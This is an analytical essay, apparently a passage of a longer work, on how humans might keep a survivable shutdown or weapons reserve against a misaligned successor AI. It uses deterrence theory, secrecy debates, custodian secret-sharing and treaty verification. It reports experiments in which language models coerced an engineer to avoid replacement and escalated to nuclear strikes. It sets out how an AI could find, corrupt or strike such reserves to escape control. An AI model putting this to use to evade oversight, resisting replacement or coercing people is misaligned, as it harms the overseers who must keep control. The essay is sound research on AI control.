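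There may be good reason for distrust. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, points out that a completely secret weapon is likely to perform poorly if its users never practice with it in realistic conditions. If a lack of testing lowered s in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.4, humans would win 38.8% of the time with a hidden reserve, compared with 40.5% with a tested reserve that the AI knew about. Secrecy would then weaken deterrence and also reduce their chance of winning. But testing can expose a reserve, as the Soviets found when their 1984 exercise put two missiles in view of American intelligence.

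### Submarines and other partly disclosed reserves

Humans can reveal that a reserve exists without revealing where it is. Missile submarines are the standard example. Every nuclear power knows that the United States has them, but a rival that can't find the ones at sea can't destroy them in a first strike, so σ stays high.

Full disclosure would remove this protection. The table applies the worked example to four policies, on the assumption that publishing the reserve's location would lower σ from 0.8 to 0.3.

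| Policy | σ | AI's estimate that a reserve exists | Waiting seems to pay | Striking seems to pay | The AI's choice | Humans' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | – | 0% | 0.85 | 0.9 | Strike | 10% |
| Hidden | 0.8 | 10% | 0.825 | 0.857 | Strike | 53.2% |
| Existence known, location secret | 0.8 | 100% | 0.595 | 0.468 | Wait | 40.5% |
| Existence and location known | 0.3 | 100% | 0.595 | 0.738 | Strike | 26.2% |

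Publishing the reserve's location leads to a war that humans are unlikely to win. An AI that knows about the reserve waits only while σ is above about 0.56, so humans can safely publish a detail about it only if σ would stay above that level.

Governments can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, while apparently feeding them false technical information. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long cite this as a case in which partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence without revealing how to counter the weapon. Holmes similarly argues that leaders should reveal a capability but conceal the technical data behind it. Humans could shut down an isolated copy of the successor in front of witnesses without explaining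 the method. An AI might dismiss a bare claim that they could do this, as a general in Kubrick's Dr. Strangelove dismisses the Doomsday Machine as a trick.

The main weakness of a partly disclosed reserve is that its owners may not know when an adversary has discovered the hidden part. In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet submarines, and Soviet leaders at first didn't know it. Long and Green, in an earlier article, conclude that forces meant to survive a first strike have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed, because American intelligence learned to track both submarines and mobile missiles. If humans think σ is 0.8 but the successor has found enough sites to lower it to 0.2, striking is worth 0.792 to the successor and it attacks, surprising officials who thought they had deterred it.

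Green and Long's theory implies that the successor would not let officials know it had found the reserve. The AI's knowledge of the location would be hard to replace, and humans could make it worthless by moving the reserve. Green and Long expect a state to stay silent under those two conditions. Officials would therefore learn little from seeing no sign that the AI had found the sites.

A team whose only job was to find the reserve might discover such a leak first. Holmboe (1992) reproduces a proposal to give research on the survivability of American missile submarines its own line in the 1970 budget, separate from research on hunting enemy submarines, even though the technologies were similar.

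A reserve is also more useful if it can survive for a while after its location leaks. Once the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home, they could protect them in areas known as bastions. Stefanick (2025) describes how air defenses, mines and fixed sensors can protect submarines there, and notes that a navy can both protect its submarines and hide them.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that new technologies in combination could allow continuous tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, though the same technologies might also help their owners deceive an enemy. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, examined the technologies expected to expose submarines and found that only one, AI processing of passive sonar signals, improved detection, and that it did so gradually. Sanchez considers it highly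 unlikely that missile submarines will come under threat in the coming decades. That is encouraging for partly disclosed reserves at sea, but a navy searching for foreign submarines must rely mostly on its sensors, whereas a successor that ran the ports and supply systems of both powers might have easier ways to find them.

### What an opponent can learn from silence

Keeping quiet about a reserve can itself give an AI information. Economists who study disclosure have a standard argument for why. Suppose that reserves range evenly in strength from 0 to 10, and that any owner can prove their reserve's strength with no downside. If every owner stayed silent, an observer would assume an average strength of 5, so owners of reserves above 5 would do better to reveal them. The observer would then assume that the remaining hidden reserves averaged 2.5, so owners of reserves above 2.5 would reveal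 theirs too. This continues until only the owners of the weakest reserves are silent, and the observer can treat silence as a sign of weakness.

The argument fails if disclosing a reserve weakens it. If disclosure reduced a reserve's strength by 2 points, because the enemy could prepare for it, only owners of reserves stronger than 4 would reveal them, and the enemy would infer an average strength of 2 from silence. If the reduction were 5 points or more, nobody would reveal anything, and the enemy would learn nothing from silence. Clandestine capabilities lose much of their value when revealed, so an enemy should learn fairly little from silence about them.

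Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, thinks leaders can often reveal their strength credibly with little disadvantage to themselves. In one of his several examples, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria during difficult negotiations in 1887. If Lindsey is right, an opponent has more reason to treat silence as a sign of weakness.

American officials made that inference in 1950. As UN forces advanced into North Korea, China threatened to intervene but made few visible preparations. In late November, the American command estimated that it faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". More than 300,000 Chinese troops had entered the country, marching over mountain roads and hiding from aircraft by day. Their counterattack defeated an offensive that General MacArthur had expected to end the war by Christmas.

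Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China hid the troops that might have deterred the United States in Korea. Revealing them might have prevented war between the two countries, but it might also have made China do much worse in that war, because American air power could have destroyed troops that assembled in the open. In the usual theory, by contrast, a strong state should do something a weak state would be unwilling to imitate, because this gets it a better deal.

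In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Before fighting, the other side can pay to mobilize more forces. Suppose a strong demander wins with probability 0.8 if the opponent doesn't mobilize and 0.5 if it does, while for a weak demander the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. Mobilizing costs the opponent 0.2, which is worthwhile against a strong demander but not a weak one, so the opponent mobilizes only if it thinks the demander is at least 50% likely to be strong.

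A strong side making demands wants its opponent to think it is strong while they bargain but weak if they fight. Slantchev shows that a strong side will sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse deal to keep the advantage of surprise if war follows. Silence about strength is therefore not clear evidence of weakness. A misaligned successor might likewise accept strict limits because it expects to do better in a war against humans who underestimate it.

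Secrecy can arise even when neither side begins with anything to hide. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that choose how much to arm before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, although this creates a risk of war. Rival governments that built a successor AI together might hide reserves from the AI and, for this reason, from each other.

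In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) study the danger of secrecy. In their model, when a rival would see a state arming, the threat of preventive war deters the state from trying, and peace prevails. When the state can arm unseen, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it has. A successor that thought humans were likely to build secret reserves after the handover might therefore attack even if they had built none.

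In the worked example, uncertainty can also prevent an attack. The AI waits as long as it thinks the reserve has more than about a 28% chance of existing. Suppose its initial estimate is 40%. If humans who have reserves announce them three times out of four, silence lowers the estimate to about 14%, and the AI strikes. If humans never comment either way, the AI learns nothing from silence, so its estimate stays at 40% and it waits.

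A policy of never commenting would protect even humans who had no reserve. They would win 15% of the time, when the scheduled upgrade replaced the AI, instead of 10% if it struck. Mahnken goes further and suggests that the United States could undermine a rival's confidence by hinting at weapons that may not exist. Such hints would be risky with a successor that could investigate them, because if it found that one claimed reserve was false, it would probably doubt the real ones too.

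### Deterring an AI or defeating it

Revealing a reserve helps deter an attack, while hiding it helps humans win if deterrence fails. If humans mainly want to avoid a war, they should let the successor know that a survivable reserve exists but keep its location secret. A fully hidden reserve makes more sense if they expect the successor to attack whatever they do, or if they care much more about winning than about what a war would destroy.

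Hiding a reserve that is too vulnerable to deter an attack can serve a third purpose, which is to avoid provoking one. One AI described earlier would coexist with undefended humans but attack if it knew they had a reserve with σ = 0.05. It would remain peaceful if it thought the probability of such a reserve was below about 71%. Making the reserve survivable would be better still, because the AI would attack if it discovered a vulnerable one.

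Humans who are unsure whether to disclose a reserve can keep it secret at first and reveal it later, but they can't make an AI forget a reserve they have already revealed. Waiting is also risky, because an AI that first learns of a reserve during a crisis may treat the announcement as a bluff or as a sign that an attack on it is near.

Humans could also keep two reserves, one known and one hidden. The US Defense Department takes this approach with its weapons. Green and Long report that Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said it would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". Suppose humans in the worked example add a second reserve with the same properties as the first, and the AI knows about only the first. The known reserve still keeps the AI from striking first. If people discover that the AI is misaligned and use both reserves, the chance that at least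 one works is 84%. Their overall chance of winning rises from 40.5% to about 51%, close to the 53% that a single hidden reserve gave them. If the AI came to suspect the second reserve, it would have even less reason to strike, provided that reserve was also hard to destroy.

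## Arguments over hiding a reserve from a successor AI

Unlike the known rivals that states hid weapons from, a successor AI does not exist yet, and whatever people publish now about stopping it may end up in its training data. Some philosophers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether people should discuss such plans in public at all.

### Two arguments for silence

In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, Stenseke (2025) defends two arguments that people who worry about controlling artificial general intelligence shouldn't talk about it. The argument from counter-productivity is that a misaligned AI could use people's work on controlling it to defeat that work, unless they keep the work secret. The argument from suspicion is that open discussion of control may make the AI more likely to treat people as a threat.

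The counter-productivity argument applies when the AI is already hostile. It assumes that the AI can obtain the plan and that the plan works less well once the AI knows it. The suspicion argument applies when the AI might otherwise have left people alone, and even a useless plan could alarm it. In his post *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, Stenseke relates both arguments to the idea that misalignment could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which writing about hostile AI helps to produce it.

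An AI that read a detailed plan to restrain it would learn how far people are prepared to go, which it could not learn just from knowing that they have a general motive to restrain it. This is a reply to an obvious objection to the argument from suspicion, that silence would conceal very little because any AI able to threaten humanity could work out for itself that people would want to control it.

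Stenseke considers and rejects objections to both arguments for silence, but he leaves open whether anyone should adopt the policy, because other considerations could outweigh these arguments. He thinks the arguments probably extend to research on aligning AI, though less directly. He also recommends topics that people can safely discuss whether or not they adopt the policy.

Counter-productivity is a strong reason to hide a reserve's location but a weak reason to hide its existence. The suspicion argument is harder to apply because it depends on when the AI thinks people would use the reserve. The coexisting AI in the earlier model would tolerate even a vulnerable reserve if it thought people were very unlikely to use it against a peaceful AI. Publishing strict rules for using the reserve might reassure such an AI. If people said nothing, the AI would have to guess, and it might assume the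 worst if it then discovered the reserve.

### Keeping safety plans off the internet

Park (2022), in *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet*, defended a prediction he had made a month earlier. He had argued that companies would train their AIs on as much text as they could get, so researchers should treat any safety plan they posted online as compromised. For example, if they planned to shut an AI down when it showed a particular sign of misalignment, the AI could learn to hide that sign.

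As evidence, Park reported that ChatGPT, then newly released, could list published safety plans and suggest how an AI might exploit each one. This shows that the system had absorbed the discussion, but not that the knowledge would help an AI win a conflict. One reader complained that he was answering an objection nobody had made. Critics of his original post had accepted that AIs would read the plans, and disagreed with him about other things.

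His original case anticipated five objections, including that a plan that needs secrecy was never a good plan. He replied with game theory. In chess, where both players see the whole board, the best strategy works even if the opponent knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it in advance, so the best strategy is to choose at random and keep the choice secret. He thought conflict with a misaligned AI would often resemble rock-paper-scissors.

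The location of a reserve fits this description well. Suppose people can put a single shutdown device at any of ten sites, and the AI can destroy three sites before they respond. If the AI can predict which site they will choose, σ is 0. If they choose by rolling a ten-sided die and the AI doesn't learn the result, σ is 0.7, even if the AI knows about the die and all ten sites.

This partly answers another reader, who objected that "security through obscurity is not security". Security engineers distrust a system that is secure only while nobody knows how it works, but they rely on secret keys, and a randomly chosen location is a kind of key. The objection is much stronger against a shutdown command that relies on an undisclosed chip flaw, which the AI could find.

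The other objections concerned whether secrecy was worth the trouble:

- A dangerous AI might win whether or not it had read the plans. He answered that this assumes a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, for which he saw no strong case.
- People might align the AI on their first attempt. He thought they would more likely need several attempts, and that secrecy would make each one safer.
- Research would slow down. He accepted that this was a real cost, but pointed to the Manhattan Project as secret research that had moved quickly.
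- Researchers already weigh the risks of publishing for themselves. He doubted that anyone could judge those risks well case by case, and preferred a general rule against posting sensitive plans.

Critics doubted that the benefits of secrecy outweighed its drawbacks. A reader named Jay, whose comment Park quotes, pointed out that secrecy helps only against an AI that is misaligned, capable of serious damage if it has the plans, and incapable of similar damage without them. Jay thought few AIs would fall into that range. Park replied that the range might be wider if AI improved slowly.

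The disagreement is over whether secrecy lowers the overall chance of losing to a misaligned AI, since it may also slow safety research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that open research leaves a 20% chance of misalignment and that a misaligned AI that has read the plans wins 80% of the time. The overall chance of losing to it is then 16%. If secrecy cuts the AI's chance of winning to 60%, but slower safety research raises the chance of misalignment to 30%, the overall chance of losing rises to 18%. In this example, secrecy is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment stays below about 27%.

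Secrecy does much less harm to alignment research when it covers the location of a reserve, because researchers don't need the coordinates of a missile to make progress. Park thought secrecy mattered most for plans that depend on it, such as plans for monitoring an AI. People could therefore reject his general rule and still hide the details of a reserve.

Another criticism was that most safety plans aim to prevent an AI from developing dangerous goals, and an AI that wanted to be aligned might benefit from reading them. Similarly, an aligned successor that knew about a reserve could help guard it against terrorists or a rogue general, while one that didn't know might mistake it for an enemy weapon.

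### Confidential research on countermeasures

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more limited kind of secrecy. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argues that even good regulation might fail to prevent a rogue AI, so humanity needs a "Plan B". He wants researchers to develop safe AIs that can defend people against rogue ones, and to keep their defensive methods confidential. Publishing the methods would make it easier for bad actors, or a rogue AI with internet access, to design attacks that get around them.

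Bengio also wants the researchers to withhold any advances they make in AI capability. He expects rogue AIs to depend on the latest published research, so defenders who keep their own advances secret could stay ahead. He compares this to military secrecy, except that the expected conflict is between humanity and rogue AIs.

Bengio proposes that a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies do the work, rather than a single government or company. The laboratories would receive mostly public funding, share their progress with each other, and follow rules against using their AIs for military or economic dominance. If one of them created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good AIs of at least equal ability.

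Spreading the work in this way guards against the abuse of power but makes leaks more likely. If ten laboratories each have a 5% chance of leaking a secret, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Limiting the secret to a few people creates a different danger. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the small group of decision-makers in a secret AI project would most likely end up with a superhuman AI that they wrongly believed was aligned. The few people who knew about a hidden reserve could be just as wrong about whether it worked.

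A joint successor undermines Bengio's plan in two ways. The successor would contain the best work of both rivals, including their unpublished work, so AIs held in reserve would probably be weaker than the one they had to fight. And his network consists of democracies, so in a settlement between the United States and China it would leave out China. He expects the laboratories to share some safety methods with all countries, but China could reasonably regard a confidential American program to defeat the treaty's enforcer as a threat to China too.

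### Planning for an AI that knows everything

The opposite view is that a future AI will know about every preparation people make, so people should use only fallbacks that work even without secrecy. The AI could read messages and purchase records and notice a warehouse that used too much electricity. It could also work out where sensible officials would hide something, unless they had chosen the place at random.

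This view still allows for small secrets. Chip makers could build chips that stop after a certain number of calculations unless someone enters a secret code. The AI could know exactly how the lock works and still be unable to open it without the code. A code is also easier to hide than a missile, because a person can memorize it.

An AI that has found most of a hidden reserve might not know whether any of it remains. Suppose the AI has located four shutdown sites and thinks there is a 25% chance of a fifth. If one surviving site is enough to stop it, it can't put its chance of a successful first strike above 75%, and it may prefer to keep searching. That delay helps people if they use the time to discover that the AI is misaligned.

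The assumption that the AI knows everything may be nearly true of a joint successor. Under Dai's early proposal for merging AIs, the parent AIs would transfer all their information to the new one. An American AI that had helped plan a reserve would then pass on the reserve's location. The American AI's designers could try to remove that knowledge before the transfer, but the Chinese side would be checking for sabotage and would have good reason to ask what they were removing.

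People could avoid this only by hiding the reserve from the parent AIs as well. They would have to plan and supply it without using any AI that helped design the successor, or any network that such an AI monitored. This would be difficult for governments that already relied on AIs to run their armed forces. Hiding a reserve of older AIs would be even harder, since a parent's own records describe the files used to make a stored copy of it.

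### Hiding a reserve from treaty inspectors

A government that keeps a reserve against a joint successor also has to hide it from the other government. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes verification as a way for states to assess compliance with a treaty and deter violations. Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty that bans independent military power would look for weapons outside the successor's control and computers missing from the inventory, and a reserve would contain both.

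*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay on how AI could end the rivalry between great powers, gives several reasons to think such inspection could work well enough: AIs could train a successor together, inspect each other's weights and hold the weights in joint custody, and concealment at scale is hard. If so, the difficulty of concealment that makes the treaty enforceable also makes a large hidden reserve impractical.

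Smaller reserves would be easier to hide, but adding sites to make them survivable increases the risk of discovery. Suppose inspectors have an independent 5% chance each year of finding each site. A single site would have a 60% chance of staying secret for ten years, while the chance that five sites would all stay secret that long is less than 8%.

A government that succeeds in hiding a reserve of missiles from inspection learns that its partner can do the same. It may then want a larger reserve to protect itself against the partner as well as the AI, which would revive the competition that the successor was supposed to end.

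The successor would probably run the inspections, since its job is to enforce the treaty. Hiding a reserve from inspectors would then mean hiding it from the AI. An aligned successor would also have to act against an illegal reserve, perhaps by seizing it. Such a seizure would reveal little about the successor's goals, because an aligned AI and a misaligned one would both do it. If the treaty allowed the reserve, an attack on it would be strong evidence of misalignment.

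### What discovery would mean to the partner and the AI

If Chinese inspectors found a hidden American device that could disable the successor, they might not be able to tell from the hardware whether it was a precaution against misalignment or preparation for an American attack. Disabling the successor could be the first step in such an attack because China would lose its protection.

Suppose China thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States plans to cheat. It expects a cheating partner to keep a hidden reserve 90% of the time, and an honest but nervous partner to do so 20% of the time. Finding a hidden reserve should raise China's estimate from 5% to about 19%. That may be enough to end the settlement, even though the United States is probably still honest.

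Suppose the treaty lets each side keep a declared reserve. An honest government would have much less reason to hide another one. If it did so only 2% of the time, finding a hidden reserve would raise the estimated chance of cheating to about 70%. Permitting some reserves would therefore make hidden ones much better evidence of cheating, and honest governments would be less likely to arouse suspicion by accident.

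The successor might react to the discovery more strongly than the partner would. A reserve protected by secrecy would have a σ close to zero once the AI found it. Even an AI that preferred coexistence might then attack, because learning that officials had lied for years to hide the reserve could easily convince it that they would use the reserve without cause.

The partner's reaction could also endanger the successor. If the settlement began to collapse, each government might try to disable the AI before the other could take control of it. An aligned successor would have to stop them to keep the peace, while a misaligned one would have a motive to attack both governments first.

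### Declaring reserves without giving away their locations

The two governments could avoid much of this danger by agreeing on the type and number of partly disclosed reserves each may keep, much as they keep missile submarines. Each would still need to check that the other's hidden sites held only what the treaty allowed.

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of its nuclear sites, while North Korea feared that the list would give the United States targets to bomb. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit itself to a full list at the start but reveal the sites one at a time.

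Their method uses a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of digits. Nobody can feasibly recover the message from the string or find two messages that produce the same string. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, roughly a mile apart. For each point, North Korea records what is there or that it has no site there. It adds a random number to each entry so nobody can guess an entry and check the guess against its hash. It then hashes the entries and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single string represents the whole list.

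North Korean diplomats could bring that string to the negotiations on a piece of paper. When they later revealed a site, they would show its entry and the few hashes that connect it to the string, which would prove that the site had been on the list from the start without revealing any others. If the Americans suspected an undeclared site, they could name its coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether the list included it. Inspectors would wait for a later visit if the site was listed, and otherwise a special inspection would follow.

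Two governments could list their reserves in the same way, but every inspection would expose a site. Suppose one government declares ten shelters for stored AIs and secretly puts offensive weapons in three of them. Inspectors who visit three shelters at random have a 71% chance of finding a violation, but they expose 30% of the reserve. If there are 100 smaller shelters and 30 hold weapons, inspectors who visit three still have a 66% chance of finding a violation and expose only 3% of the reserve. A reserve of many small, identical sites would therefore be easier to verify safely, as well as harder to destroy.

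Challenges over suspected sites would be riskier, because a government that confirmed a site was on the list could reveal a target. A misaligned successor could feed suspicions about particular sites to one government's inspectors and learn from the answers. The treaty could limit the number of challenges each year and require human inspectors to conduct them without connected devices, though the successor might still notice where they traveled.

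The successor might also break the hash function. Philippe and colleagues report that nobody had recovered a message from the hash functions that American standards recommend, and they suggest combining several functions so that only one needs to be secure. A very capable AI might find a weakness common to all of them. A King's College London report suggests storing national declarations on a blockchain, a shared encrypted record that nobody can alter. That would help states check each other, but a successor could keep a copy and spend decades looking for a way to read it. The paper version seems safer if the two governments can keep it in a vault.

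### Dividing the details among custodians

Somebody still has to know where the reserves are, but people could divide the information so that no single custodian could betray all of it. Standard methods can split a secret among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, but any two learn nothing from their shares.

The number of custodians needed involves a trade-off. The table assumes there are five custodians. The AI has a 10% chance of corrupting or hacking each one, and each has a 30% chance of being dead or unreachable after a first strike. These probabilities are invented and assumed to be independent.

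| Custodians needed | Chance that the AI learns the secret | Chance that people can't recover it after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 47% |

If custodians are independent, as the table assumes, requiring two or three of them looks much better than either extreme. But an AI that could hack one custodian's phone could probably hack the others, so the real chance that it learned the secret would be higher than the table shows. Custodians who used different equipment, or none, would be closer to independent.

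Some of the custodians could come from the partner government. If using the reserve required consent from both sides, neither could secretly disable the successor before attacking the other, and the reserve would no longer look like preparation for a breach. But a misaligned successor would have to deceive only one government to block the reserve's use. If each government had an 80% chance of agreeing in time, and they decided independently, the chance that the reserve could be used in time would be only 64%. Letting either government act alone would raise that chance to 96%, but would bring back the fear of a surprise attack.

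Custodians also retire. If five positions each change hands every ten years, 25 people will have held part of the secret within fifty years. If the AI has a 10% chance of getting each person's part, its chance of getting three different parts rises from 0.9% with the first five custodians to about 33% with all 25. People could prevent this buildup by moving the reserves and dividing up the new locations whenever a custodian left, but each move would give the successor another chance to see where the reserves went.

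## Experiments with human players and language models

Nobody has run an experiment in which an AI decides whether to destroy a fallback that people hold against it. The closest evidence comes from laboratory games in which people can strike first to protect themselves, and from simulations in which language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face replacement or a nuclear crisis. These experiments test some assumptions of the models above, including that fear alone can cause an attack.

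### People who attack out of fear

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, built a two-player game about striking first. The players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. A deactivated player loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the attacker, so this hostile act also protects the player who does it. In effect, each player holds a reserve with a survivability, σ, of zero, and both know it.

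A player might deactivate an opponent out of spite, or out of fear that the opponent is spiteful. Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate these motives from each other and from the effect of trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it. They also found that mutual trust can considerably reduce hostility.

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) simplified the problem further with a game in which attacking costs the attacker a little and the victim much more, and neither player has an incentive to attack. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway, merely because the other player could. Simunovic's thesis on how the game developed, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes people who pay to protect what they have left even with no reasonable grounds to expect an attack.

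A small fear of being attacked is enough to make attacking seem worthwhile. For example, if an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 and the victim's by 10, and whoever attacks first is safe, a player does better to attack once the opponent is more than 10% likely to attack.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a study with 176 participants, confirmed that fear promotes attacks in the game and spite does not. If the opponent has no means of attack, players have no reason to fear it, and spite is the only motive left. People who hold a reserve would therefore have little urge to use it against an AI that could not hurt them. But a successor that controls the weapons of two blocs might frighten officials into attacking it even if it is peaceful.

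Neither study found that the opponent's group affected how often people attacked. That is mildly encouraging, but the groups were "minimal", based on trivial distinctions, and a person differs from an AI much more than members of these groups differed from each other.

In two experiments, *Preemptive strikes* varied the risk that the other player would attack, and a higher risk led to more first strikes. This fits the bargaining models, in which each side attacks once its estimate of the danger passes a threshold. But part of the effect in one experiment came from a loss of hope, which those models leave out. Officials who believed their reserve would survive an attack might wait longer both because they had calculated the odds and because they felt less hopeless.

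A committee would probably control a real reserve, and groups may behave differently from individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, 2016) set individuals and three-person groups against each other in all four combinations. They built on earlier findings that belonging to a group activates greed and facing one activates fear. Both effects could apply to a successor facing a committee, or to a committee facing thousands of copies of a successor.

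### People who attack because they are losing power

The games above mostly concern preemption. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the preventive motive with a game that closely follows the two-round bargaining model. In each round, a rising power makes an offer, and a declining power accepts it or fights. Between rounds, the rising power's chance of winning a war increases.

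Players started fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also made war less likely. High costs of fighting almost eliminated war, at least for some kinds of first offer.

These results support the advice to install a reserve before the handover. If people add to it afterward, they are the rising power and the AI is the declining one. Small additions should then be safer than large ones, and additions that come with an enforceable promise should be safer still. The experiment can't show whether an AI would believe the promise. It also gave the declining power no way to destroy the source of the other side's growth, which an attack on a half-built reserve would do.

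All these players were people, and they could lose only their experimental earnings. Those losses were still real to them, but no one can say with confidence that losses in a simulation are real to a language model.

### Language models that learn they will be replaced

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave 16 language models access to a simulated company's email and let them send messages, according to *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison's blog post about the research. In one scenario, the emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and contained private information about the engineer responsible for the change. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 often tried to coerce the engineer.

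DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's account of an Anthropic study, reports that either a conflict between the model's goal and the company's or a threat of replacement without any such conflict could trigger harmful behavior. When Anthropic removed both, the models behaved ethically. Every model tested showed some form of the harmful behavior, and some let a fictional executive die when that served their goals.

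Anthropic's experiment is the best available evidence that a threat to an AI's continued operation can cause it to act against people. It applies only partly to fallbacks, because the threat was immediate. A model about to be replaced has a motive to preempt an imminent threat, while a dormant reserve would give a successor a motive to prevent a later one. The replacement was also easy to stop, because it depended on one person whom the model could pressure. Anthropic compared this scenario with one that had no threat. A comparison with a replacement that no pressure could stop would show whether a fallback's ability to survive an attack deters one.

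DLA Piper also notes that the models consistently chose harmful actions when ethical options were unavailable. That condition matters to anyone designing a fallback, because a successor might be able to ask for a review of a decision to shut it down. A scenario that closes off such options can't show how many models would have taken them. The easiest change to the design would be to add an official channel through which a model could object and get a hearing.

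### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number up to 1,000 but showed the models only a description. Nuclear-level moves also had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than intended, and only the side that made the move knew this was an accident.

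#### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had time limits of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the limit won. Eleven of those 12 ended in a knockout, six of them well before the limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. With deadlines, its typical peak escalation rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning).

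With so few games, luck could explain part of this. If deadlines had no effect, GPT-5.2's wins would still split at least this unevenly about 6% of the time. The evidence that deadlines affect escalation is stronger. Counting its games against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines. Chance alone would produce that split only about 0.3% of the time.

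The larger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. Open-ended games were about alliances and the rise and decline of great powers. Games with deadlines included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, which could make a leader more aggressive even without a time limit. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He writes that in early rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 backed down even in the scenario about an expected attack. But he gives no figures for those rounds, and that scenario is not among the nine open-ended games he counts.

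Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's average action from 78 to 200 but barely affected the other two models. Claude's average went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180. So a deadline may make a cautious system aggressive but have little effect on one that is already aggressive.

For a joint successor, the obvious deadline is a scheduled replacement or audit. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". In another game, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. A clean record may therefore be weak evidence of what an AI will do just before a date on which it expects to lose everything. Open-ended review, with no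 fixed date for replacement, might be less provocative, but nobody has tested this.

#### Expected attack and vulnerable forces

One scenario closely resembles the first-strike problem. In it, the player read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

The models responded differently. Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn, the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose this option. Claude doubted the intelligence reports, which were labeled as only moderate confidence, and opened a game against Gemini by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini then de-escalated. Claude noted that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, but gradually increased the pressure and won.

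The same warning led to nuclear war within four turns in one pairing and to an initial retreat in another. First-strike models predict what a rational player should do at a given σ. How an AI's training leads it to interpret doubtful evidence about the other side's intentions may matter as much.

Payne's tournament can't show whether vulnerable forces changed the models' choices, because he did not vary vulnerability separately from the states' other traits. The profiles rated one state's forces as highly survivable and the other's as moderately survivable, but the first state also had a more cautious leader and 1,944 warheads to the second's 347. Each model played both states, and Payne reports that its style stayed much the same whichever state it played.

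The game's rules did not match the story of a disarming first strike either. Even in an all-out exchange, nuclear forces lost only about 18% of their strength per turn, before an adjustment for relative power. A player who struck first won by gaining "territory", the game's measure of advantage, rather than by disarming the enemy. The models reacted to a sentence that described their forces as doomed, although most of those forces would have survived under the rules.

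#### Threats that did not deter

Nuclear threats and nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 14% to 18% of those that involved actual tactical nuclear use or worse, depending on which of Payne's counts is used. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") worked 27% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

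This is only weak evidence against reserves that are meant to deter, because of two features of the game. The models made these threats when they were already in a crisis, mostly to make an opponent retreat. Getting an opponent to give up something it is fighting for is harder than persuading it not to start a fight. Payne also made the contest constant-sum, so a player gained nothing by ending a crisis peacefully. A successor that would coexist with people has more to lose by attacking than any of these models did.

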